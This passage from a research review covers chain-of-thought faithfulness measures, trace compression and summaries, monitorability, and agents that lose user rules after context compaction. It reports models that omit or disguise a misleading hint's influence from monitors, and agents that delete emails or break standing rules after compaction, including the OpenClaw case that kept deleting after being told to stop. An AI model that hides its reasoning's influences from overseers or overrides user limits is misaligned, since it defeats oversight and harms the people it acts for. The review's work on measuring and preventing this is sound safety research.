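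The single-step test has the same weakness. A model that can answer from the question alone will "recover" the answer from any sentence, even an irrelevant one. Another problem is that some steps state the conclusion. In Basu and Chakraborty's example of an 11-step diagnosis, deleting the third step, about a blood count, leaves the eleventh, which names the disease. Nikankin and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping only questions that the model usually got wrong without reasoning and removing any step that gave away the answer.

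### Steps that cover for each other

Deleting one step at a time can also miss important steps when the answer is overdetermined. In the example of Emma and the vault, the test would count 0% of the premises as necessary. Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection that if single steps are enough to recover the answer, the model isn't combining information along several routes. But their reply depends on the single-step test, which has the weakness just described. There can also be several routes when no single step is sufficient, as with Emma's premises. Their classification labels this pattern of low necessity and low sufficiency "Random Guess". They do accept that their figures may overstate how much reasoning is decorative.

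Deleting steps cumulatively gives a better idea of how many steps a trace can lose without changing the answer. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer. Checking every subset of *T* steps would take 2ᵀ tests, or more than a million for 20 steps. They instead remove the step whose loss does the least harm, test again, and stop when removing any remaining step would change the answer. This takes at most about *T*² tests.

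On average, this removed 46% of the steps and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps in solutions to MATH-500 problems could be removed if researchers deleted only one at a time. The studies used different models and procedures, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but we'd expect this gap if many steps were replaceable individually and not together.

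A minimal core is only one of the sets of steps that would be enough to support the answer, so the procedure can discard a step that is unnecessary only because it kept another. In Emma's case, it might keep the security escort and discard the PIN and the fingerprint, though either would have worked as well.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to detect replaceable steps without searching for a core. They alter the numbers in a step and measure the change in the model's confidence in its answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

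TTS = ½ (|change with context intact| + |change with context altered|)

Suppose the earlier steps contain the same information as the step being tested. With the earlier steps intact, altering the tested step lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.94. With the earlier steps altered, it lowers confidence from 0.70 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255, whereas the step would seem to do nothing if only the first comparison were used. Even with both comparisons, about 35% of steps by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% by Qwen3.6-35B still scored 0.005 or less on the MATH benchmark.

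This handles steps that can each support the answer alone, but not Emma's vault, where the PIN premises work only in combination. Losing one premise doesn't change the answer while other routes to it remain, and keeping one isn't enough to preserve the answer when everything else is corrupted, so both halves of the score could be close to zero.

Influence can also be spread over so many steps that testing any single step misses it. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but was never mentioned. They copied longer and longer openings of these traces into a prompt without the hint. In tests on 40 questions, the chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the opening got longer, with no single sentence responsible. A colleague's remark about the backup could work the same way, by making the agent slightly less inclined to check the network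 at each point.

### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers often use deletion to measure faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model states is what actually produced its answer. A valid measure should give higher scores to traces that are known to be faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested this against human annotations. For a trace of *T* steps with answer *a*, the standard deletion score is

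(1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | full trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

On 633 traces by two small models, the score's AUC was 0.349, worse than guessing. For traces with wrong answers, the score was indistinguishable from guessing. Among traces with correct answers, those that annotators considered faithful averaged 0.230, while those considered after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can recompute a missing step, while a model justifying an answer it got some other way depends more on the text. If so, silent recomputation biases the score rather than just adding noise, because it makes the better reasoner look less faithful.

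A prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, did much better, with an AUC of 0.782. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that judges are bad at identifying important steps, because the judge here was predicting a human verdict on a whole trace rather than the measured effect of a single step. A judge that reads text may also agree with human annotators partly because both respond to the same features of the text.

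Human opinion isn't the only evidence for this reversal. Angdembay and colleagues also found it in traces where they knew that a hint had changed the answer. They cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), who reported AUCs below 0.5 for related measures. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that work used tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate computations it must have made. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal between two models, where removing the whole chain of thought changed the more faithful model's answers less.

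*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that the "ground truth" in each of these tests is tied to particular tasks and constructions, so a measure that fails on hinted multiple-choice questions might do better on agent logs. Still, a deletion score can point the wrong way, so it needs to be checked on the task at hand before anyone relies on it.

### Which sense of load-bearing each measure captures

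All of these measures concern causal importance, but they compare the original step with different things:

| Measure | What the original step is compared with | Steps it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Whatever the model would usually write next | Steps it nearly always writes |
| Counterfactual importance (*Thought Anchors*) | A next step with a different meaning | Steps whose content returns later |
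| Resilience-adjusted importance (*Thought Branches*) | Traces in which the content never returns | Steps that other content can replace |
| Necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | A corrupted step with a new continuation | Steps behind a wrong answer |
| Single deletion | The same trace without the step | Steps the model can replace or work out again |
| Minimal core | A shorter trace that gives the same answer | Steps on the routes it discards |

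None of these measures tests whether a step is logically necessary. Sentence 3 of the backup log could score zero on most of them if the agent would have blamed the backup anyway, yet the seven-sentence argument would still fail without it. The measures also don't capture verdict-relevance unless researchers replace the model's answer with an auditor's verdict and run the test on the auditor.

Deleting a step and having a model answer again from the altered text tells us least about how the model first reached its answer. The test is more relevant to summaries, because their readers also work from an altered text. If a model given the question and Summary A still names the backup as the cause, the omission hasn't changed its answer, whether or not the summary contains a good reason for it.

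## Compressed and summarized reasoning traces

Researchers judge most methods for shortening a reasoning trace by whether a model still gives the right answer. The four main methods are deleting parts of a finished trace, training a model to write shorter traces, having another model summarize the trace for display, and showing only the answer text that follows it. With any of these methods, the answer can be right even when the argument for it has been lost.

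### Deleting parts of a finished trace

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so researchers look for parts that a model can do without. One popular guide is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. If the model gave each possible token *t* the probability p(t), the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A token's entropy is 0 when the model gave one option all the probability and 0.69 nats when it split the probability equally between two. Some researchers recommend deleting low-entropy text as predictable, while others recommend deleting high-entropy text as noise.

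*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared both recommendations, keeping high-entropy sentences and keeping low-entropy ones, with deleting sentences at random. The researchers kept a fixed share of each trace in its original order and made the model answer immediately. Across six models, neither method reliably beat random deletion. When half or more of the trace was removed, gpt-oss-20b kept 78% to 90% of its usual accuracy on competition mathematics with random deletion, 60% to 89% with the high-entropy sentences, and 40% to 79% with the low-entropy sentences.

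Random deletion ignores the argument, so its success needs an explanation. One possibility is repetition. If *m* sentences contain the same statement and each sentence survives with probability *r*, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

Suppose the answer appears five times in a trace and each of three supporting steps appears once. If we keep each sentence with 50% probability, the answer survives about 97% of the time, but all three steps survive only 12.5%. The model can then copy the answer from a text that no longer supports it. If each step also appears five times, all three survive 91% of the time, but an accuracy score can't distinguish this case from the first.

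Long traces seem to repeat their reasoning as well as their answers. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller "student" models on shortened traces from larger "teacher" models, then measured the students' accuracy on new problems. Deleting whole steps lowered accuracy by similar amounts whichever of three methods ranked the steps. They conclude that the methods agree on a core set of important steps.

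Their own figures give only weak support for this. They measured overlap as the number of steps both methods kept, divided by the number at least one kept. If each method keeps a share *k* of the steps at random, the expected overlap is about k/(2 − k). When the target was to delete half the steps, the expected overlap was 0.33, and the measured overlap between entropy and LLMLingua2, a tool trained to identify important words, was 0.36. When the target was to delete 30%, the expected overlap was 0.54 and the measured overlap was 0.53. Entropy agreed much more with the third method, but both rely on the model's own token probabilities. The steps may have been interchangeable, which would also explain why random deletion works.

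### Numbers without sentences

With single tokens, by contrast, keeping the low-entropy ones did beat random deletion on mathematics problems. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* traces this advantage to numbers. When the context calls for a digit, the model has few plausible choices, so digits tend to have low entropy.

Keeping only the numbers as plain text worked badly. The researchers then ran each model on its full trace, saved its activations (the internal values it computes at each token), and inserted them at the positions of the kept tokens. With this "patching", numbers making up 10% to 20% of the trace restored nearly full accuracy. On one set of competition problems, an average of 9% of the trace was enough to reach 90% of full accuracy. Reaching that level with randomly chosen tokens took 32% of the trace with patching and 73% without it. On science questions, where numbers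 matter less, keeping them was no better than keeping random tokens.

The other 80% to 90% of the trace was not necessarily padding, because a model's activations at a number depend on all the text before it. Each patched number can therefore carry information from the deleted words, whereas a person reading the same tokens would see only digits. The researchers conclude that the information is spread throughout the trace, and they use patching to study models, not as a practical way to compress text.

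Even without patching, a model can sometimes answer correctly from text that nobody could follow. One problem asked for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). Given only the lowest-entropy 10% of the trace, which begins "n+1+2+2333133333", the model answered 27. Given only the numbers, it answered 729, a larger cube that is also the sum of three consecutive integers, even though "27" appeared several times in the text.

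### Readable text and student accuracy

Lighter pruning can leave the text readable. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) deleted one token at a time, always choosing the token whose loss least reduced the probability that a model gave to the remaining reasoning and the answer together. After a 30% cut, a model judge rated 62% of 1,000 school arithmetic traces as fully coherent. The other 38% had minor gaps in their connecting words or phrasing, and none had severe ones. The judge also found the key quantities clearly preserved in 94.5% of the traces.

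This is good evidence that moderate pruning needn't produce gibberish, but weaker evidence that the pruned text can stand alone, because the judge saw the original beside it and could easily fill in the missing words. Arithmetic is also a favourable case, because equations and symbols express most of the argument and the method tends to keep them. It tends to delete pronouns and other referring words early. The backup log has no equations, and its warrant, "The job needs that lock to write", relies on "that" to identify the lock. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also caution that the order of deletion isn't a causal explanation of how the model reached its answer.

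They found that students trained on these pruned traces outperformed students trained on traces of the same length from other pruning methods. Student performance is a sensible measure if the aim is to make training more efficient. But the student doesn't have the teacher's trace when it takes the test, so its score can't show whether any particular trace still contained a complete argument.

Lyu and colleagues' other experiments show how far student accuracy can depart from preserving the argument. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite traces at four levels:

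- deleting redundant words;
- deleting or rephrasing individual steps;
- merging several steps into new statements;
- discarding the original structure and rebuilding the reasoning from a fixed template.

Student accuracy on mathematics fell as the rewriting became heavier. On general knowledge and science questions, merging steps or rebuilding the reasoning worked as well as lighter editing, and sometimes better. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these questions allow many valid explanations, so heavy rewriting can remove noise without breaking a unique chain of calculations. Heavy rewriting is therefore useful for training on such questions, but a student can evidently do well after learning from text that no longer follows the teacher's reasoning.

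Accuracy in mathematics also depended on which tokens were deleted. When the researchers aimed to delete 30% of tokens, entropy-based pruning removed 30% of the mathematical symbols and LLMLingua2 removed 15%. Students trained on the entropy-pruned traces did much worse under heavy compression, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers kept entropy-based pruning from deleting symbols. Accuracy can therefore reveal the loss of a step that the student needs to learn a calculation, but it is less likely to reveal the loss of a reason when several explanations would teach the same answer.

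### Training a model to write less

A pruned trace can be compared with its full version, but a model that has learned to reason briefly may never have produced a longer trace. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three training methods that encourage shorter reasoning in different ways.

ThinkPrune cuts each response off at a fixed length and rewards the model if the remaining text has the right answer. L1 states a target length *b* in the prompt and gives a response of *n* tokens the reward

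c − α|b − n|

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. It adds to the reward for a correct response an amount proportional to

0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Three correct responses of 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens would score 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on this formula.

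None of these rewards depends on what the reasoning contains. If two traces correctly blame the backup, but one is shorter because it omits the fact that the job needs the lock, the group length penalty favours the shorter one. The reward for a right answer encourages the model to keep steps that help it reach that answer, but not steps that only a reader needs.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

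Researchers worry that pressure to shorten reasoning traces could make them less faithful to the process that produced the answer. They also worry about its effect on monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues define in *Monitoring Monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent will cause harm. The monitor is usually another language model.

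A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. It might give a poor account of how the model chose a line of code but still reveal that the model was cheating on a test. Guan and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, a faithful trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

The g-mean² score measures monitorability by multiplying the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and passes 95% of negative ones scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

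Some of their tests come close to checking whether a necessary step is present. They use problems with only a few routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether a monitor can find a valid route in the trace. In one example, the model seems to have used the Chinese remainder theorem to get the right answer, but the trace is confusing and never mentions the theorem, a problem that a test of the answer alone would have missed.

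Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. If the predictor's accuracy is a₀ without the trace and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, an increase from 0.70 to 0.80 gives a score of 0.33, because the trace removed a third of the errors. Across three models, this score fell significantly in 11 of 15 trained versions. With L1, Olmo3-7B's traces became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38.4% to around 21%.

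ThinkPrune, however, shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% without lowering the faithfulness score, and the group length penalty shortened them by 65% while raising the score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Shorter traces aren't necessarily less faithful, at least by this measure.

Even where the score fell, the main cause was usually that the trained models had become less consistent, not that steps were missing. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no explanation will let a predictor exceed 60%. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less with changes in length (0.46). In a test on diabetes records, one trained version of Olmo3-7B still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and its score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

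The traces also lost some useful information. When a change to the question changed the model's answer, the trace became a worse guide by a further 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 versions. These are the cases where a reader most needs to know what the answer depended on.

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a user's views had influenced a model's advice. No trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. Acknowledging a user's politics may take only one sentence, so even a short trace can include it.

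Medical questions with misleading cues were harder. Most trained versions lost 0.1 or less, but every model lost more than 0.2 under the tightest length limit, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor and listed length penalties among the possible threats to monitorability. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results, how much training had shortened a model's traces was a better guide to monitorability than how long the traces were. The most compressed version of Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83.

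The shortened medical traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that 40% of responses giving the cued answer had ignored the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A word-overlap score would count the cue as preserved, even though it had changed from the reason for the answer to a remark that agrees with it. The colleague's comment that "it's usually the backup" could survive in a shortened log in the same way.

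These results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that were trained on mathematics, and they don't cover complex agent tasks. In the framework that Lewis-Lim and colleagues adopted, the monitor is also told which influence to look for, so its task is easier than that of an auditor who doesn't know what to suspect.

### Summaries for display

Users of leading commercial models usually can't read the full trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the thinking text that developers receive from Claude is always a summary written by a different model. Recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no thinking text by default. No setting returns the raw chain of thought.

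The version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide written for GPT-5.5 also offers optional summaries but not the raw reasoning. A newer version, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, still describes the reasoning tokens as internal. Google describes Gemini's thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the thinking, and its stated aims for them include preventing misuse and adding little delay. The "key ideas" could be the steps that support the answer or just the main topics the model considered. Examples from Anthropic and OpenAI show how different the contents of a summary can be. Anthropic's example lists three divisions that show why the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, so a reader can check the result. OpenAI's example is for a question that needs no derivation, about the capital of France. It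 describes Paris as a well-known fact and is mostly about how to word the reply.

A right answer is even weaker evidence of a good summary than of a good pruned trace. A model that answers from a pruned trace has used the shortened text, but Claude doesn't receive the summary of its thinking, so a bad summary can't make its answer worse. When Anthropic's default setting leaves the thinking field blank, the model still reasons in full and the developer still pays for that reasoning.

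The length of a summary also doesn't show how much reasoning took place. Google's limits on thinking apply to the raw thoughts, and Anthropic charges for the full thinking tokens. A developer could compare the billed token count with the summary's length to estimate how much was left out, but this wouldn't show whether a necessary step was missing. Findings about monitoring full traces also don't automatically apply to these summaries.

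### Reading only the answer

The text after the trace is meant to answer the user's question, and it can do that without recording everything that influenced the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the thinking and answer texts of 12 open-weight models on questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

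| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Thinking omits the hint | 48 | 1,236 |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, so someone who read only the answer would have missed it. The answer omitted the hint in 63% of the 9,222 cases where the thinking mentioned it. The hint appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of all cases.

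The rate varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, though truncated answers may have raised the second figure somewhat. Models were more open about following a professor, where the rate was 38.7%, than about using unethical information such as leaked answers, where it was 62.7%. Young suggests that training on the final answer may teach models to leave out suspicious-looking influences, but the study didn't test this.

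The keyword search makes the exact figures uncertain. It counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in ordinary reasoning and were more likely to do so in the much longer thinking texts. It could also miss a paraphrase in either text. A model might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, so neither a mention nor a matching answer proves that the hint had an effect.

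Guan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion without relying on keywords. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Asking the model follow-up questions helped, but mainly when the monitor could also read the new reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which describes the same research, reports a smaller improvement when the monitor saw only the model's answers to those questions.

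### Evidence missing from the full trace

Sometimes a trace lacks the decisive evidence even before anyone shortens it. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie gave six small open-weight models questions with and without the correct answer presented as a user's guess. They then examined 180 cases in which adding the guess changed a model's answer from wrong to right. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the explanations didn't acknowledge the guess. Of those, 36.7% to 58.6% still gave a logically valid argument for the answer.

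In the valid cases, the guess appears to have been causally important but not logically necessary. A summary could keep every step of such an argument and score perfectly against the trace without revealing why the model changed its answer. Someone would have to rerun the model without the guess to discover its influence.

This does not necessarily conflict with Young's finding that 88% of thinking texts mentioned the hint, because Young counted any relevant keyword, while Richards and colleagues required the explanation to use the guess or check the reasoning against it. Four of the six models Richards and colleagues tested were also ordinary chat models asked to explain their steps, rather than models trained to reason before answering.

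Richards and colleagues used a small sample, one person labelled all of it, and some answers might have changed after any alteration to the prompt. They claim only that such explanations exist, not that they are common in normal use. They suggest relying more on records of what an agent did, such as its searches and tool calls, because those steps did take place. If the agent in the backup log had queried the database, its record would show that it checked who held the lock, but not whether the result led it to blame the backup.

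## Agents that continue from their own summaries

Claude never receives the summary of its thinking, but an agent that works for hours must often rely on a summary of its own work. In compaction, a summary replaces the agent's earlier history so that the input fits within the context window, the model's input limit. The agent then continues from the summary, so an omission can change what it does next.

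### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which most popular agents resemble:

1. The agent adds the user's message to its history and sends the history to the model.
2. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a test.
3. The agent runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.
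4. When the history passes a set length, the agent sends it to the model with an instruction to summarize it.
5. The summary replaces the history, and the work continues.

The next compaction starts from a history that already contains the first summary. The agent usually keeps the full log in storage, but summarizing it from scratch for every message would be too expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that having Claude Fable 5 write a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

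*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that Codex gives the model. The summary should cover progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining work, and any data needed to continue. This includes rules, but the model must choose what to include before it is clear what the agent will need.

*KVMem* (2026) explains the risk with a short argument. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary leaves things out, there can be two different histories with

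C(H₁) = C(H₂)

Suppose the user said "delete nothing until I confirm" in one history and "delete whatever you like" in another. If both summaries read "The user wants a smaller inbox. Next: delete old promotions", an agent with only the summary can't tell whether it must wait for confirmation before deleting.

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the size of a summary. They compare compaction to a puzzle from communication theory, in which Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message, and Bob then has to answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. The shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a given level is also the shortest summary that does so. For example, an agent might need to remember which *N* software packages a project uses, out of *U* possible ones. To answer every later question of the form "does it use this one?" correctly, the summary needs at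 least

N log₂(U/N) bits

For 1,000 packages out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits.

Real summaries can fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on its output were close to random guessing, while a standard data structure of the same size made far fewer errors.

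The theory covers only a single compaction and leaves repeated compaction as an open problem. It also doesn't explain why a summary would lose a short rule. "Delete nothing until I confirm" is five words long, so almost any summary has room for it. If the rule disappears, the summarizer kept something else instead.

### A standing rule as a premise

An agent deciding whether to delete an email is doing practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Its premises might be that the user wants a smaller inbox, that this email is an old promotion, that the agent should delete nothing until the user confirms, and that the user hasn't confirmed. Together they support waiting. Without the confirmation rule, the other premises no longer support waiting and instead favour deletion, so the rule is logically necessary to the decision to wait. It is also causally important if the agent would have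 deleted the email without it.

Losing the same rule barely changes scores on metrics that compare whole texts. If the rule takes up 10 of the 100,000 tokens in a history, its loss can lower BERTScore recall by at most 0.0001.

A rule like this also rarely shows up in the rest of the log. Work on a file produces edits, test results and error messages that mention it, but when an agent obeys an instruction not to delete anything, the log just contains no deletions. A summarizer looking for progress and next steps may find nothing after the original message to suggest that the rule matters.

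### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, according to Fortune (2026). Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent it several messages, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but had to run to the host computer to stop it.

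Yue wrote that the same workflow had been reliable on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. That entry says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose summary is AI-generated, says that it deleted hundreds.

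The explanation fits the order of events but doesn't account for everything. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after it received new instructions to stop.

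Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told to. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, they sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

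The summary kept the rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The rest of the summary may explain some of these deletions. In one session, it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails instead of suggesting deletions, which could weaken the effect of a reminder. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

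### When the rule drops out of the summary

Chen (2026) tested a wider range of rules in *Governance Decay*. An agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, it is asked to do something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final action, so the main result doesn't depend on a model judge.

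Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models under several conditions. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it. These figures include some runs in which Chen deliberately encouraged the rule's omission, but a smaller check, in which three model judges reviewed 81 compactions, gave nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

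That comparison could still mislead, because the rules that summaries drop might also be the ones that models are more inclined to break. A further experiment with GLM-5.1 is better evidence of cause and effect. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it. Restoring the rule to the same summary reduced the rate to 0%. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule when given a long, uncompressed history, so the length of the text wasn't the problem.

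GLM-5.1's good record after ordinary compaction seems to come from its summaries. In a test of five company rules, GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 13% of runs with GLM-5.1's summaries and in 93% with its own. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A model that follows rules well can still break them if another model summarizes its history badly.

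Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for general safety rules. For example, no model disclosed a customer's social security number after compaction. Training already makes models reluctant to do that, so they can still refuse after losing the written rule, but it doesn't teach them a particular company's spending limit.

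As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in normal use, because Chen deliberately set tight limits and every final request invited a violation. In ordinary work, a lost rule may never matter again.

### How often summaries lose constraints

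Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark for what they call side constraints, which are continuing instructions about how to do a task. Removing one leaves the goal unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable. For example, "Email Sarah" is a goal, and "show me drafts before you send anything" is a side constraint.

The researchers inserted 15 such constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, summaries of these histories retained only 17% of the constraints. Putting a constraint near the end of the history usually helped, as did introducing it with "This is an important constraint". With gpt-oss-120b and one common summary prompt, that label raised retention in tool-using sessions from 24.4% to 38.3%. Summaries were least likely to retain constraints on how the model should reach an answer.

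The setting was harsh in that the researchers reached 100,000 tokens by joining separate conversations, an average of 128 for each long chat. A summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force, although the inserted text usually included the words "for the rest of this session". But when the researchers used 126 constraints already present in real coding tasks, without joining anything, no method retained more than 28.6% of them.

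Results from real sessions with users are more encouraging. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. A model extracted 269 user constraints, and a model judge rated 81% of them as preserved in the next summary. The gap between 17% and 81% may partly reflect differences in models, histories and judges. The definition of a constraint also matters, because Salle and colleagues included specifications of what to build, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the goal.

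Summaries dropped 6.2% of those specifications, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. A second judge, from a different company, was stricter overall but found the same pattern.

### Why task scores hide the loss

In their main experiments, Salle and colleagues measured whether compaction makes agents worse at long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training small language models. They triggered compaction at lengths from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Compacting earlier means compacting more often per task, which creates more chances to lose information.

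For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scores barely changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper task with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came later. Results on the training task varied too much to support a conclusion.

The summaries still lost rules, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The program-building task had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one was missing from the first summary, about two from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Once a summary dropped a rule, later summaries could not recover it.

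The number of missing rules varied widely by model. Of the three rules, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 on average, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably produced more of the late summaries. The rise from one missing rule to more than two may therefore be due partly to which models were still compacting and partly to gradual loss.

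Scores stayed flat because an agent can use its files to recover much of what the summary left out. After compaction, it can read the code it has written, run the tests and see what remains to be done. A rule against using the internet isn't in the code, so the agent can't recover it that way. The score doesn't reveal this loss, because it measures how well the program works, and an agent can break the rule and still write a program that works perfectly.

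Much the same would happen to the backup log. After compaction, the agent could check the schedule to see when the backup now runs, but the schedule wouldn't show why the agent had moved the backup or that a user had told it not to touch the backups.

When Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs a score of zero, the adjusted scores fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. The ordinary scores stayed flat. Compaction may have contributed to the rule-breaking, but runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agents more time to break a rule for any reason.

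Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so a dropped rule can't explain them.

These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen measured how agents respond to a forbidden request after losing the rule. Salle and colleagues let agents work on ordinary tasks, where the chance to break a given rule may not arise between one compaction and the next. Losing a rule could therefore have a large effect when that chance arises but little effect on the average.

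### Keeping rules outside the summary

Since a summary may drop a rule, Chen proposes storing the rule outside the summary. With "pinning", the software that runs the agent keeps an exact copy of each rule, inserts it after every compaction, and checks that it is still present. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Pinning used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a typical history at the point of compaction.

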